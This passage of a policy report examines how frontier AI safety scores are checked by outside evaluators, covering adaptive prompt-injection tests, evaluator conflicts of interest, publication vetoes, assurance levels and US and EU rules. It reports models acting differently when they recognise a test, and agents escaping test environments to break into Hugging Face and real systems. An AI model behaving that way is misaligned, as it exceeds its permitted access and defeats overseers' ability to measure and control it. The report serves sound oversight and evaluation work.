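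Researchers disagree about how much credit such progress deserves. Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence should not count as secure if a day of ordinary computing can overcome it. Their standard comes from cryptography, where breaking a good system would take more computing than anyone has. No current defence for language models comes close to meeting that standard, and a standard that every product fails doesn't help a buyer choose between products. A defence that adds hours to an attack will deter a casual criminal, but it offers less protection against a well-funded attacker or anyone who can copy a method that someone else has found.

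In an adaptive test, successful attacks are much easier to verify than failed ones. The tester can save a successful attack, and an outsider can rerun it on the pinned version within minutes. Nobody can verify a week of failed attempts by skilled attackers this way, so the tester should log everything they tried. Developers can add the successful attacks to the fixed test for the next release to check whether an update has reopened an old weakness.

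### Models that recognize a test

Even a strong attacker may get unrepresentative results if the model behaves differently during tests. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2, 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether it behaves as its developer intends) in 96% of cases. This problem is especially likely when a fixed test is reused, since the model may come to recognize the same artificial mailbox or website.

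Recognizing a test doesn't necessarily make a model behave better. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes an OpenAI study that compared how well six models respected warnings in a safety test and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, although they mentioned being tested far more often there. Their beliefs about the test's purpose seem to have mattered more. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they guessed the purpose correctly, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought the test was checking whether they would resist prompt injection, which would mean ignoring the warnings. The researchers caution that the test cases only approximately matched the real ones.

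Developers rarely publish enough to correct for the effect of a model believing it is being tested. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complains that Anthropic reports signs of Mythos 5.2 acting on this belief in 43% of audit transcripts, but says little about how the belief changed its behaviour. Prompt-injection scores lack the same information. If a model is more suspicious of strange emails when it thinks it is being tested, the measured attack success rate will be too low, and an outsider who reruns the test in the same artificial mailbox will reproduce the error.

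## Whether outside evaluators are independent and well enough equipped

An outside evaluator has less reason than the developer to want a flattering score, because it isn't selling the product. But it may want another contract, and it usually needs the developer's permission to test an unreleased model or publish what it finds. Outside testing therefore removes only part of the bias. How much remains depends on who chooses and pays the evaluator, who controls the report, and how much time and access the evaluator gets.

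### Who chooses and pays the evaluator

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards to the organization that ran it and to that organization's funders. Developers ran 68% of the 519 evaluations themselves. A small group of outside evaluators ran the other 166 or so. The same evaluators appear in several developers' cards, and some of them receive money from developers whose models they help test. The study could trace only the relationships that evaluators and funders disclose, so there may be others.

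OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says the company offers all its outside assessors compensation, in money or free use of its models, though some decline. No payment depends on the results. That rules out the most obvious conflict of interest, but an evaluator on a flat fee still has an incentive to please the developer in order to win the next contract. This is true of any commissioned tester, including Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic hired for the auto mode test.

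Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, compare conflicts of interest in AI assessment to those in the collapse of the energy company Enron. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned millions in consulting fees from Enron and ignored signs of fraud. Koivula and Tlaie add that an assessor may hold shares in an AI company or hope for a job there.

Anthropic's choice of Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator raises a similar concern. Faculty will work inside Anthropic with access like an employee's. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Accenture also works with another part of Anthropic to promote its tools to businesses, and the two companies' press releases did not address the possible conflict. Nobody has shown that this relationship affected a finding.

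Evaluators that refuse payment from AI companies can still depend on them. METR takes no money from the companies or their employees, but NPR reports that METR has acknowledged that access to unreleased models and free computing gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them. METR also shares a research centre with some AI company staff, and some of its people have close personal relationships with people at those companies. Ties like these are hard to avoid in a field of a few dozen organizations, where people with the right expertise have often worked together.

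An evaluator's ties can also bias it against the developer. Curi (2026, *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for their closeness to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that takes catastrophic risks from AI very seriously. An evaluator with that background might be too quick to see danger. Disclosing ties helps readers allow for bias in either direction, but it doesn't show how large the bias is.

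### Who approves the report

Contracts between developers and evaluators are rarely public (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, *Frontier AI Auditing*, 2026), but OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts in November 2025.

Under one excerpt from an OpenAI agreement, evaluators may use their work for research and academic publication only if the use is noncommercial, it reveals no confidential information, and OpenAI approves it in writing beforehand. Confidential information includes the outputs of unreleased models and anything the evaluator creates or discovers by using them. An evaluator that finds a serious weakness before release therefore can't publish it without OpenAI's permission. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the clause doesn't limit its reasons for refusing. The agreement's terms are confidential too, which could make it hard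 for an evaluator to explain why a report never appeared.

A second contract excerpt is less restrictive. Its confidentiality duties end after two years, except for trade secrets, and don't cover noncommercial research on publicly available versions. An evaluator with this contract could repeat its test after release and publish the result, but it couldn't do this for a version that lacks safeguards and that OpenAI never releases.

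Because OpenAI controls publication, tests under the first excerpt are not independent, even if the evaluator works for free.

Developers who can veto publication can distort the public record without editing any report. Suppose ten evaluators test similar models and three find serious problems. If developers block two of those three reports, readers will see one bad result in eight instead of three in ten.

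Developers may be able to influence a report without using a veto. METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, investigated the incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that the two nonprofits changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report after feedback from OpenAI, which also redacted nonpublic information. They say nothing else important to their conclusions was removed, and they stand by their findings. But they acknowledge that their wish not to deter developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents influenced their drafting and editing.

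Developers have since promised evaluators more freedom. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon agreed. Yet two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that both companies were still seeking strict control on October 5. Anthropic replied that evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said that it doesn't seek approval over a report's full text, but only redacts confidential information and lets evaluators disclose whether the redactions were major.

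If OpenAI's contracts now match that description, they are a clear improvement on the 2025 terms, because a right to redact is much narrower than a right to refuse. But what a company considers a trade secret may be what a reader needs to judge the risk. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) therefore want evaluators to state whether any redaction is material to their conclusions.

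Evaluators also rely on employees who are willing to talk to them. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. One of the two says that former colleagues are now afraid to speak.

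### How much time and access evaluators get

Several evaluators have adopted AEF-1, a voluntary standard of "minimum operating conditions" from the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) says the standard covers access to the model, pay that depends on results, and when evaluators should step aside because of a conflict of interest. Evaluators that follow it publish their answers to a list of questions about their working conditions.

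The nonprofit SecureBio ran biology tests on OpenAI's Astra before release. Under the AEF-1 standard's guidance, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. SecureBio agreed to five and got four, so it reduced the scope of its work. Although the standard did not prevent this shortfall, it led to its public disclosure.

| Assessment | Time | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| SecureBio, biology tests of Astra | 4 business days, after agreeing to 5 | Reduced scope |
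| METR at Anthropic, monitoring of internal agents | 3 weeks on site | One evaluator, some of the monitoring systems |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, the Hugging Face incident | 6 days over 3 visits, after planning 2 days | No chance to query the model involved; fuller transcripts only on the last visit |

A lack of time biases results in the developer's favour even if the evaluator is honest, because an evaluator with four days instead of 20 is less likely to find the strongest attack or the best harness. SecureBio's case is not unusual. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another evaluator, says outsiders often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power".

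More access can make a large difference. In its three weeks at Anthropic, METR found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, some of which it would probably have missed without detailed knowledge of the company's systems. At OpenAI, however, METR and Redwood had so much material and so few people that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

In September, evaluators set out minimum conditions in a public letter. More than 200 researchers have signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. According to Reuters, the conditions include independent control of findings, broad access to the companies, and protection from retaliation. The Forum's conditions cover embedded evaluators, but SecureBio's four days suggest that outside testers need a guaranteed minimum of time just as much.

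Evaluators also need to keep their test items secret, but testing a hosted model means sending those items to the developer's servers, so a held-out test may not stay held out after its first use. Technical protections could help. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot in which, according to Google DeepMind staff, Google could not see the evaluator's prompts. The staff expect this to matter most for cybersecurity tests and tests by governments.

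### Faults in outside test environments

Outside evaluators also make mistakes. For example, models reached real systems from the test environments of outside companies that Anthropic and OpenAI had used. SC Media reports that two of the organizations affected in Anthropic's three cases didn't notice until Anthropic told them. In one case, harmful software from the exercise ended up on real computers.

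Irregular fixed the single fault that caused its clients' incidents and notified those affected. It has since described further work on improving its set-up documents, sharing forensic evidence and rechecking its environments.

Anthropic counted three cases in about 141,000 runs, or one in 47,000, which is no reason to distrust outside results in general. But it counted only runs in which a model reached a real system. A faulty environment can spoil a score even if the model never leaves it, for example by giving the model unexpected internet access that lets it look up an answer.

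If two developers hire the same evaluator, one fault can affect both sets of results, which matters more than how rarely faults occur. Agreement between the results is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. The risk is greater when the same few evaluators appear in many system cards.

In-house testing is no safer in this respect. The models that broke into Hugging Face had escaped from OpenAI's own test environment, and Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions they took. The SC Media commentary advises buyers to look for an evaluator that can trace a failure, rather than one that never fails. It recommends contracts that give clients the right to have their past runs checked against any configuration later found to be faulty.

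### What developers do with the findings

A good outside test achieves little if the developer ignores the result. To find out how often that happens, Stephen Casper and three colleagues collected 449 reports on frontier models, published by government institutes, academics and evaluation organizations between March 2023 and August 2026. Their Belfer Center study, *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, identified 1,120 distinct findings in them.

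The researchers classified 211 of the findings as adverse, meaning they concerned an identifiable model or developer and might reveal a credible hazard under developers' own safety frameworks. Of these, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk. The researchers found no adequate public response to 154 of those 179 (86%). A response counted as adequate only if the company had publicly documented a specific and proportionate measure, such as a new safeguard or a model change, and explicitly linked it to the finding.

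The 86% could overstate the share of problems that developers left unfixed, because a company that quietly repaired a weakness, or announced the repair without mentioning the evaluator, would count as unresponsive. If developers had quietly fixed half of the 154 findings, the share without any fix would be 43%. Casper also co-wrote *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* and *Frontier AI Auditing*, which both argue for more outside scrutiny, so he has a position in this debate.

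The study shows that outsiders can seldom confirm from public records that a developer acted on a serious finding. The researchers documented some effect on government policy for only 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one case involved binding action. Charnock and colleagues recommend that developers publish a response to each evaluation, with a timetable for the recommendations they accept and reasons for rejecting the others.

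### AI Assurance Levels

"Independently tested" can mean anything from four days with a model to months inside the company. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit deserves. These range from time-limited audits, which rely heavily on what the company tells the auditor, to continuous verification that would expose any serious deception.

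AI Assurance Level 1 (AAL-1) matches the best current practice. According to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*, it involves limited outside testing with restricted access to the model. An AAL-1 audit mainly supports conclusions about a particular system. AAL-2 requires auditors to see more nonpublic information, rely less on the company's statements, and examine risks across the whole company.

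At AAL-3 and AAL-4, neither of which is feasible yet, auditors would take even less on trust, and at AAL-4 they could rule out significant deception by the company. Auditors get more access as the level and scope of the audit increase. This access can include model internals, training processes, records of computing use, governance records and staff interviews.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They also want an audit's conclusions to expire automatically when the assumptions behind them stop being true, for example after the model changes. The co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, evaluators that would gain work and access if developers adopted the proposal.

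The step from AAL-1 to AAL-2 could matter a great deal for a published score. An outsider who reruns the TernMail test has to take the company's word for how many earlier runs it discarded, but an auditor with access to the company's logs, or an embedded evaluator, could count them. Charnock and colleagues note that internal records can also show that a developer's tests relied on weak attacks.

### Making evaluators less dependent

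Koivula and Tlaie propose that AI companies contribute 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI to a shared fund, or about $10 million to $50 million for each leading company at 2025 levels. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, choose the assessors and pay them. Assessors that work with only one company would rotate after a set period.

This would make an evaluator's next contract depend less on a favourable report. But the proposal relies on the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, to start the fund, and a company that disliked the fund's assessors could stop contributing or refuse them access. Rotation also has a drawback, because evaluators who stay longer understand a company's systems better. Charnock et al. suggest a different protection, in which colleagues who don't work inside the company periodically review the embedded team's findings.

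Others would still have developers pay for evaluations but restrict which evaluators they can choose. Brundage and colleagues propose accreditation for auditors, standard contract terms to keep companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, waiting periods before people move between auditing and industry, and a body that oversees the auditors themselves. California took a step in this direction in September with laws that set standards for verification organizations and create a registry of evaluators. However, Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports a warning from state legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan that evaluators still sign contracts with the companies they assess.

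A third remedy is legal protection for researchers who test the public product, which they can do at any time without a contract. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that they risk losing their accounts or facing legal threats. More than 200 researchers asked for a "safe harbor" in an open letter covered by ReadWrite's *200 AI researchers urge OpenAI, Google, Meta to allow safety checks*. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) also proposes standard forms for reporting flaws and a system for passing reports to every affected company. Such a system matters because the same weakness often affects several companies' models, and researchers who report it may tell only one company.

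Legal protection for outside evaluators costs little and gives the developer no say over who runs the tests or what they publish. But it doesn't give evaluators access to unreleased models or versions without safeguards, so it is more useful for checking robustness scores than dangerous-capability scores.

Public bodies can test models without money from developers. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that governments should fund evaluation institutes and protect them by law from the companies they assess. Such institutes can handle hazardous material and keep their test items private, but a government can still prevent them from testing a model before release, even if they are independent of every developer. Until October 11, 2026, the Trump administration blocked US companies from giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to their models, according to *Around 400 researchers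 call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026).

### Developers' objections

Security is the most serious objection. Developers fear that evaluators will carry valuable information to competitors, and on-site evaluators may come across secrets unrelated to their work. Charnock and colleagues reply that working on site can be safer than remote access, since evaluators use company-managed devices and leave with little information. Companies have also discussed having employees watch the evaluators and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Supervision could discourage staff from speaking openly, and the restriction on outside work would shrink an already small pool of evaluators and make each one more dependent on a single developer.

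Sharing documents also creates legal risk, because a court may order their disclosure. Agreements can set out how to handle such orders, but they can't eliminate the risk.

Cost is a good reason not to repeat some tests. OpenAI tested how dangerous its open-weight gpt-oss models could become if an attacker trained them further. It asked outsiders to review its method rather than repeat the work, which required computing power and expertise that few of them have. Some of their comments changed the final procedure, and OpenAI published its reasons for rejecting others. But cost is a weak reason not to repeat a prompt-injection test of a few thousand attempts, which an outsider can rerun for a modest sum.

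Delay is harder to dismiss. A developer that waits for the final model before calling in evaluators might have to postpone its release by the 20 business days in AEF-1. It could instead give them earlier snapshots during training, as Charnock and colleagues suggest. The evaluators could then develop strong attacks before the final version exists, and would need only a shorter test to check whether those attacks still work on it.

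## When an outside test should be required

Outside tests take up the time of scarce evaluators and can delay a release, so requiring one needs a good reason. There are four main options. A rule could require only disclosure, or it could require an outside test for every score in a model release, only for models above a risk threshold, or only when a score supports a particular decision.

### The competing rules

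Readers can't check whether a developer's disclosure is complete, which is a reason to require outside tests. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from a US advocacy group, quotes the California Report on Frontier AI Policy: "Transparency alone is insufficient". The California report gives the example of tobacco companies, which distorted public understanding despite the available evidence. People who would stop at disclosure argue that it takes little effort and lets anyone object, while outside testing isn't ready to be compulsory. Evaluators are few and have no agreed technical standards, and a mandatory test done badly could give a weak result official approval.

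Requiring an outside test of every score would make results comparable and stop developers from choosing which ones outsiders check. Two scores on the same benchmark can cover different tasks. OpenAI has reported results on 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, while Anthropic has used all 500. But testing every score would take a lot of work. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced about 353 evaluations that developers ran themselves. Even if each rerun took only five working days, repeating them all would occupy one team for about seven years. Much of that effort would probably go into scores that no important decision depends on.

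Requiring outside tests only above a risk threshold concentrates effort on the models that could do the most harm. However, the developer usually measures whether a model has crossed the threshold, so a company whose own tests are weak enough will never trigger the outside test that could reveal the weakness. Legislators can avoid this by setting the threshold in computing power, as California does, but computing power is a crude guide to danger. A threshold for catastrophic risk also does not protect users of an email assistant that attackers can easily hijack.

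The requirement could instead depend on how people use a score. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, similarly advises evaluators to establish why they are testing before they choose a test. A score that a hospital uses to decide whether to buy a product needs more checking than the same score in a blog post. A company could avoid this rule by denying that the score influenced its decision, so the rule would have to list the decisions it covers, such as a release or a sale to government.

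For a given decision, a test is worth its cost if

q × d × L > C

An outside test is worthwhile if q × d × L is greater than C, where q is the chance that the developer's score is wrong enough to reverse the decision, d is the chance that the test would reveal the error, L is the loss if nobody notices it, and C is the cost of the test, including any delay. This formula leaves out false alarms, which could block a good product. Suppose a test of TernMail costs $20,000 and has a 50% chance of revealing an error that would cost $500,000. The test is worthwhile if q is above 8%. But if TernMail's maker would bear only a tenth of the loss and its customers the rest, the test is worthwhile for the company only if q is above 80%. This difference is the main reason to require a test instead of leaving the choice to the developer.

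### What laws and pledges require now

None of the current rules in the table requires an outsider to rerun the test behind a published score. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) comes closest, because it calls for outsiders to test the model itself. The American rules mostly require disclosure or an audit of internal processes.

| Rule | Status | What outsiders must do | Rerun of published scores |
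|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Optional | Evaluate the model for each serious risk, with two exemptions | Not required, but counts as evidence |
| California SB 53 | Enacted 2025 | Nothing | Not required |
| New York RAISE Act | In force from January 1, 2027 | No annual audit | Not required |
| Illinois SB 315 | Audits from January 1, 2028 | Audit compliance and internal controls every year | Not required |
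| White House accord | Voluntary | Assess whether internal controls work | Not required |
| FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI proposals | Not law | Depends on the proposal | Possible as part of government evaluations |

Signing the EU Code is voluntary, and developers can comply with the underlying law in other ways, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The European Commission has had the power to enforce that law since August 2, 2026.

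Under the Code, a developer's evaluations need internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means that the result is accurate within the test setting, and external validity means that it is a good guide to the model's behaviour elsewhere. Reproducibility means that others can get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions. A developer can show reproducibility through a successful outside rerun or by giving the EU's AI Office its data, code and documentation.

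Independent evaluators must also run their own evaluations, and should usually get at least 20 business days to do so. They can't depend on the developer financially, operationally or through its management. A developer is exempt if it can't find a qualified evaluator, or if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than one already on the market that meets certain conditions.

To qualify for the exemption for similarly safe models, a model must score no higher than the older model on a set of quick benchmarks, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk. The developer can run those benchmarks itself, so weak elicitation could produce low scores that exempt the model from the outside test that would have exposed the problem. The Code reduces this danger by calling for a wide safety margin and excluding models with known differences that could materially increase the risk.

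After release, signatories must give some independent evaluators free access to the strongest version on the market and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is similarly safe. Signatories normally can't delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days. This is much better for evaluators than the 2025 OpenAI contract that required written approval for publication. The public may still see only a summary of the developer's own report, while the AI Office gets the full version with at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation.

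California requires less. Under SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), large developers must describe how they use third parties and report how far outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments. A developer could apparently comply by reporting that none did. The law bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but not reasonable statements made in good faith, so it would deter a company from inventing a score more than from running a weak test. An earlier version of the bill required annual audits from 2030, according to a California Assembly committee analysis, but the enacted law does not.

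New York will require developers to file disclosures, publish risk management documents and report safety incidents (Davis Polk, 2026). A new state office can write further rules (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

Illinois is the first state to require annual outside audits of large developers, and OpenAI endorsed its law, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* (2026). The auditors will check compliance with the law and assess internal controls. Companies must publish a summary and a redacted report, according to The National Law Review's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026).

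California's September 2026 laws regulate who may conduct such audits but don't require one. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) notes that an audit can reduce a company's legal liability, which gives developers some reason to get one voluntarily.

The White House accord that six companies signed on September 29, 2026, calls for an independent auditor or evaluator to assess whether a company's controls are working (Infosecurity Magazine, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It doesn't specify a testing method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*). The companies have since agreed to hire auditors by December 31, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). The White House's December statement gives the auditor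 the broader task of monitoring "model safety", which could include testing models, but it doesn't require the auditor to rerun the companies' own safety tests.

The US government tests some models under separate agreements. It signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

Three proposals in Congress would go further. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government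 evaluators inside AI companies, where they could in principle repeat a developer's tests.

An audit of internal controls and a rerun of the benchmark find different problems. An auditor might discover discarded runs or learn that the board never saw the results, while a rerun could show that the published score was lucky. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that reviewing a test's design can't catch errors that appear only when someone runs the test. Unless auditors decide to test models themselves, the Illinois law and the White House accord will leave most published scores unchecked.

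### Precedents in other industries

Database companies had a similar problem in the 1980s, when each vendor measured speed in whatever way suited its product. In 1988, a group of them founded the Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC) to set common rules. In its traditional benchmarks, the vendor runs the test, and a TPC-certified auditor checks the set-up and results before publication. The vendor must also publish a full disclosure report, detailed enough for others to recreate the test, and competitors can challenge the result. TPC-H, a benchmark of complex database queries, requires two runs and counts the worse one, so a single lucky run doesn't improve the score. The TPC also bans features built only to do well on its benchmarks.

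MLPerf, a set of tests of how fast computers train and run AI models, relies more on competitors to check results. Companies submit their results with code and logs, then review one another's submissions before the industry group MLCommons publishes them. In the "closed" division, all companies use essentially the same model so that the results are comparable, while the "open" division allows changes. For the training tests, companies make several runs, drop the fastest and slowest, and average the rest.

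The TPC's approach suggests a cheaper alternative to a full outside rerun. An evaluator could choose a date, watch the developer run the test on a fixed version, and keep a copy of the outputs. This would prevent the developer from picking the best of many final runs, and the evaluator wouldn't need its own computing power.

Speed is easier to verify than security. A fast result proves that the machine can run that fast under the test's conditions, while a low attack success rate may only mean that the attacks were weak. Disclosing security tests as fully as the TPC requires for speed tests would also give criminals working attacks.

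The Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), whose members include both testers and vendors of security products, has a standard for how testers publish their plans, notify vendors and handle disputes. The standard doesn't specify which attacks to use or what score is good enough.

In March, SecureIQLab (2026) announced a test under this standard of AI firewalls, which are filters that companies place around language models. The test covers up to 20 vendors and 32 scenarios, eight of which check whether the firewall wrongly blocks harmless material. Products lose marks if they stop an attack without logging it, because security staff then can't investigate. SecureIQLab says that it funds the test itself and that vendors have no influence over the method or results.

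SecureIQLab's schedule gave vendors time from June 22 to dispute findings, with results due before the Black Hat USA security conference. A dispute stage is useful because an outsider can misconfigure a product. But this one began about three months after SecureIQLab announced the plan, and a vendor can change its filters several times in that period, so buyers need to know which version a result covers.

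### Analysis: six uses of a score

The recommendations below are an analysis, not a description of existing rules. They cover six uses of a score in rising order of stakes.

| Use | What an error costs | Can readers check? | Would an outside test change the decision? | Suggested requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal tracking | Wasted work, a missed weakness | Staff can | Rarely | None |
| Research claim | Others build on a false result | Often, with code and outputs | Sometimes | Disclosure |
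| Comparison with a rival | Buyers choose the worse product | Seldom | Often, if conditions differed | Equal outside test or review by the rival |
| Procurement | Harm to the buyer and its customers | Large buyers can | Yes, if the score is near the buyer's limit | Outside test for sensitive uses |
| New default for many users | A small failure rate affects many people | Very few can | Yes, if it finds a serious weakness | Independent adaptive test and gradual rollout |
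| Release of a model with dangerous abilities | Possibly many deaths | No | Yes, if it finds more ability or weaker safeguards | Outside test before release |

A developer that uses a safety benchmark to compare this week's model with last week's can tolerate some errors in the scores, because it will soon test again. If it later cites one of those scores as a reason to release the model, that score should be checked as carefully as a release requires.

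Researchers have a reason to disprove each other's published claims. Nasr and colleagues, for example, retested other researchers' defences without any law requiring it. But their results came too late for anyone who had already relied on one of those defences, so a company shouldn't treat a research paper as a test of its product.

Buyers could not have told from the spring 2026 prompt-injection figures that Claude Opus 4.8 would do better than GPT-5.5 against the same attacks. A review like MLPerf's would help with such comparisons, because the rival could inspect the set-up before publication. A developer that refuses such a review could still publish its own score, but it shouldn't claim to be ahead.

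A large buyer can refuse to sign a contract until it gets an outside test, so a legal requirement would add little. Smaller buyers could share the cost of a test like SecureIQLab's. The type of test matters for both. If a buyer adopted TernMail's limit of 5%, an exact rerun of the test that produced the 2.0% result would probably support the purchase, but an adaptive test might not.

**New defaults.** When Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code, the change reached people who had never asked for it. If a million users each faced one attack a month, the upper bounds of 0.4% and 4% from Trajectory Labs' test would allow up to 4,000 and 40,000 successful attacks a month, respectively. That many possible successful attacks would justify a test by adaptive attackers whom the developer doesn't control.

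Waiting for that test could also have harmed users, because auto mode had blocked many more dangerous commands than human reviewers had. If a new default looks much safer than the old one, the developer should be able to introduce it gradually while outsiders test it.

The right outside test for a potentially dangerous model depends on what its developer claims. If the developer says the model falls below a dangerous threshold, outsiders should try to draw out more ability than the developer did. If the developer already acknowledges the danger, as OpenAI does with GPT-6 Astra's cyber capability, another capability test adds little, and outsiders should attack the safeguards that safety then depends on. Safeguards offer much less protection in an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads the weights can remove them. The developer also can't recall such a model, so outsiders must test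 its capabilities before release.

For the first five uses, whether a test is required can depend on the decision. Releases also need an automatic trigger, because a developer may wrongly believe that its model is harmless. A legislature could require an outside capability test for every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power, whatever the developer's own score. Some harmless models would be tested unnecessarily, but developers could no longer avoid a test through weak elicitation.

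### Retests and expiry

A test result applies only to the version tested, so important changes should trigger a new test. The Code requires developers to update their risk reports if a model's abilities or uses change materially, if a serious incident or near miss occurs, or if better evaluation methods cast doubt on the old results. More training, new tools and larger computing budgets can count as changes in ability. A developer that deliberately changes the model must finish the new assessment before releasing the change.

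The EU Code also requires developers to update their reports on their most capable models every six months, unless a model is unchanged or a stronger one will follow within a month. California requires a new report for a "substantially modified" model but lets developers explain in their own frameworks how they decide what counts.

Some test findings stay valid longer than others. If testers get a model to break into a realistic network, that finding holds for as long as the weights exist, and a successful attack shows a weakness until the developer fixes it. Failed attempts become less reassuring over time, because harnesses improve, computing gets cheaper and attackers learn.

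A practical rule would call for a retest after any of the following:

- new model weights
- a material change to the safeguards, harness, tools or permissions
- a published attack that works on a similar system
- a serious incident or near miss
- the discovery of a fault in the original test
- six months since the last test, for a robustness score on which people still rely

Small changes don't need a full retest unless an attack that failed before the update succeeds when a sample is rerun. If an update lets 3% of such attacks succeed, rerunning 100 independent attacks has about a 95% chance of producing at least one success. A developer that strengthens its filters should be able to release the improvement immediately and run the sample afterwards, so customers don't have to wait for protection.

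The six-month limit is a judgment, but research on hosted models gives it some support. If the unannounced changes that Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues suspected were spread evenly, about 35% of endpoints would change at least once in six months. The share is probably lower for closed models.

### When no evaluator is available

The EU Code allows a developer to go ahead without an outside evaluation if an early search, such as a public call lasting 20 business days, fails to find a qualified evaluator. The developer must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The Code doesn't specify how much more cautious the developer should be.

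One option for a developer with no outside result is to lower its danger threshold. In a UK AISI test, a larger computing budget improved performance by up to 59%. A developer that normally treats a score of 50 as dangerous could therefore treat anything above 31 as dangerous, since 31 × 1.59 is about 50. Even this margin might be too small, because a larger budget is only one way to draw out more ability.

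The exemption could also reward a developer for offering bad terms. If a developer gives evaluators four days and insists on a veto over publication, qualified evaluators may refuse, and the developer can report that it found none. Regulators could discourage this by requiring developers to publish the terms they offered.

Some checks need fewer specialists. A university group could recompute the score from saved outputs, or a separate team inside the company could rerun the test without knowing the first result. The developer could also deposit the tested version with a government institute for later examination. These checks might be enough for a product comparison, but none replaces a skilled outside attacker.

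Lawmakers can delay an outside testing requirement to give the field time to add evaluators. California's abandoned audit requirement would have taken effect in 2030 for that reason, and Illinois chose 2028. But evaluators have less reason to hire and train staff if nobody has to use them, so a firm date is better than an indefinite delay.

If a model could contribute to mass deaths, a shortage of evaluators is a reason to limit its release rather than waive the test. The developer could keep the weights private, give a small group of vetted users access, and expand access after an outsider has tested the model. A low-risk product could launch without an outside test if the developer makes clear that nobody outside the company has checked the score.
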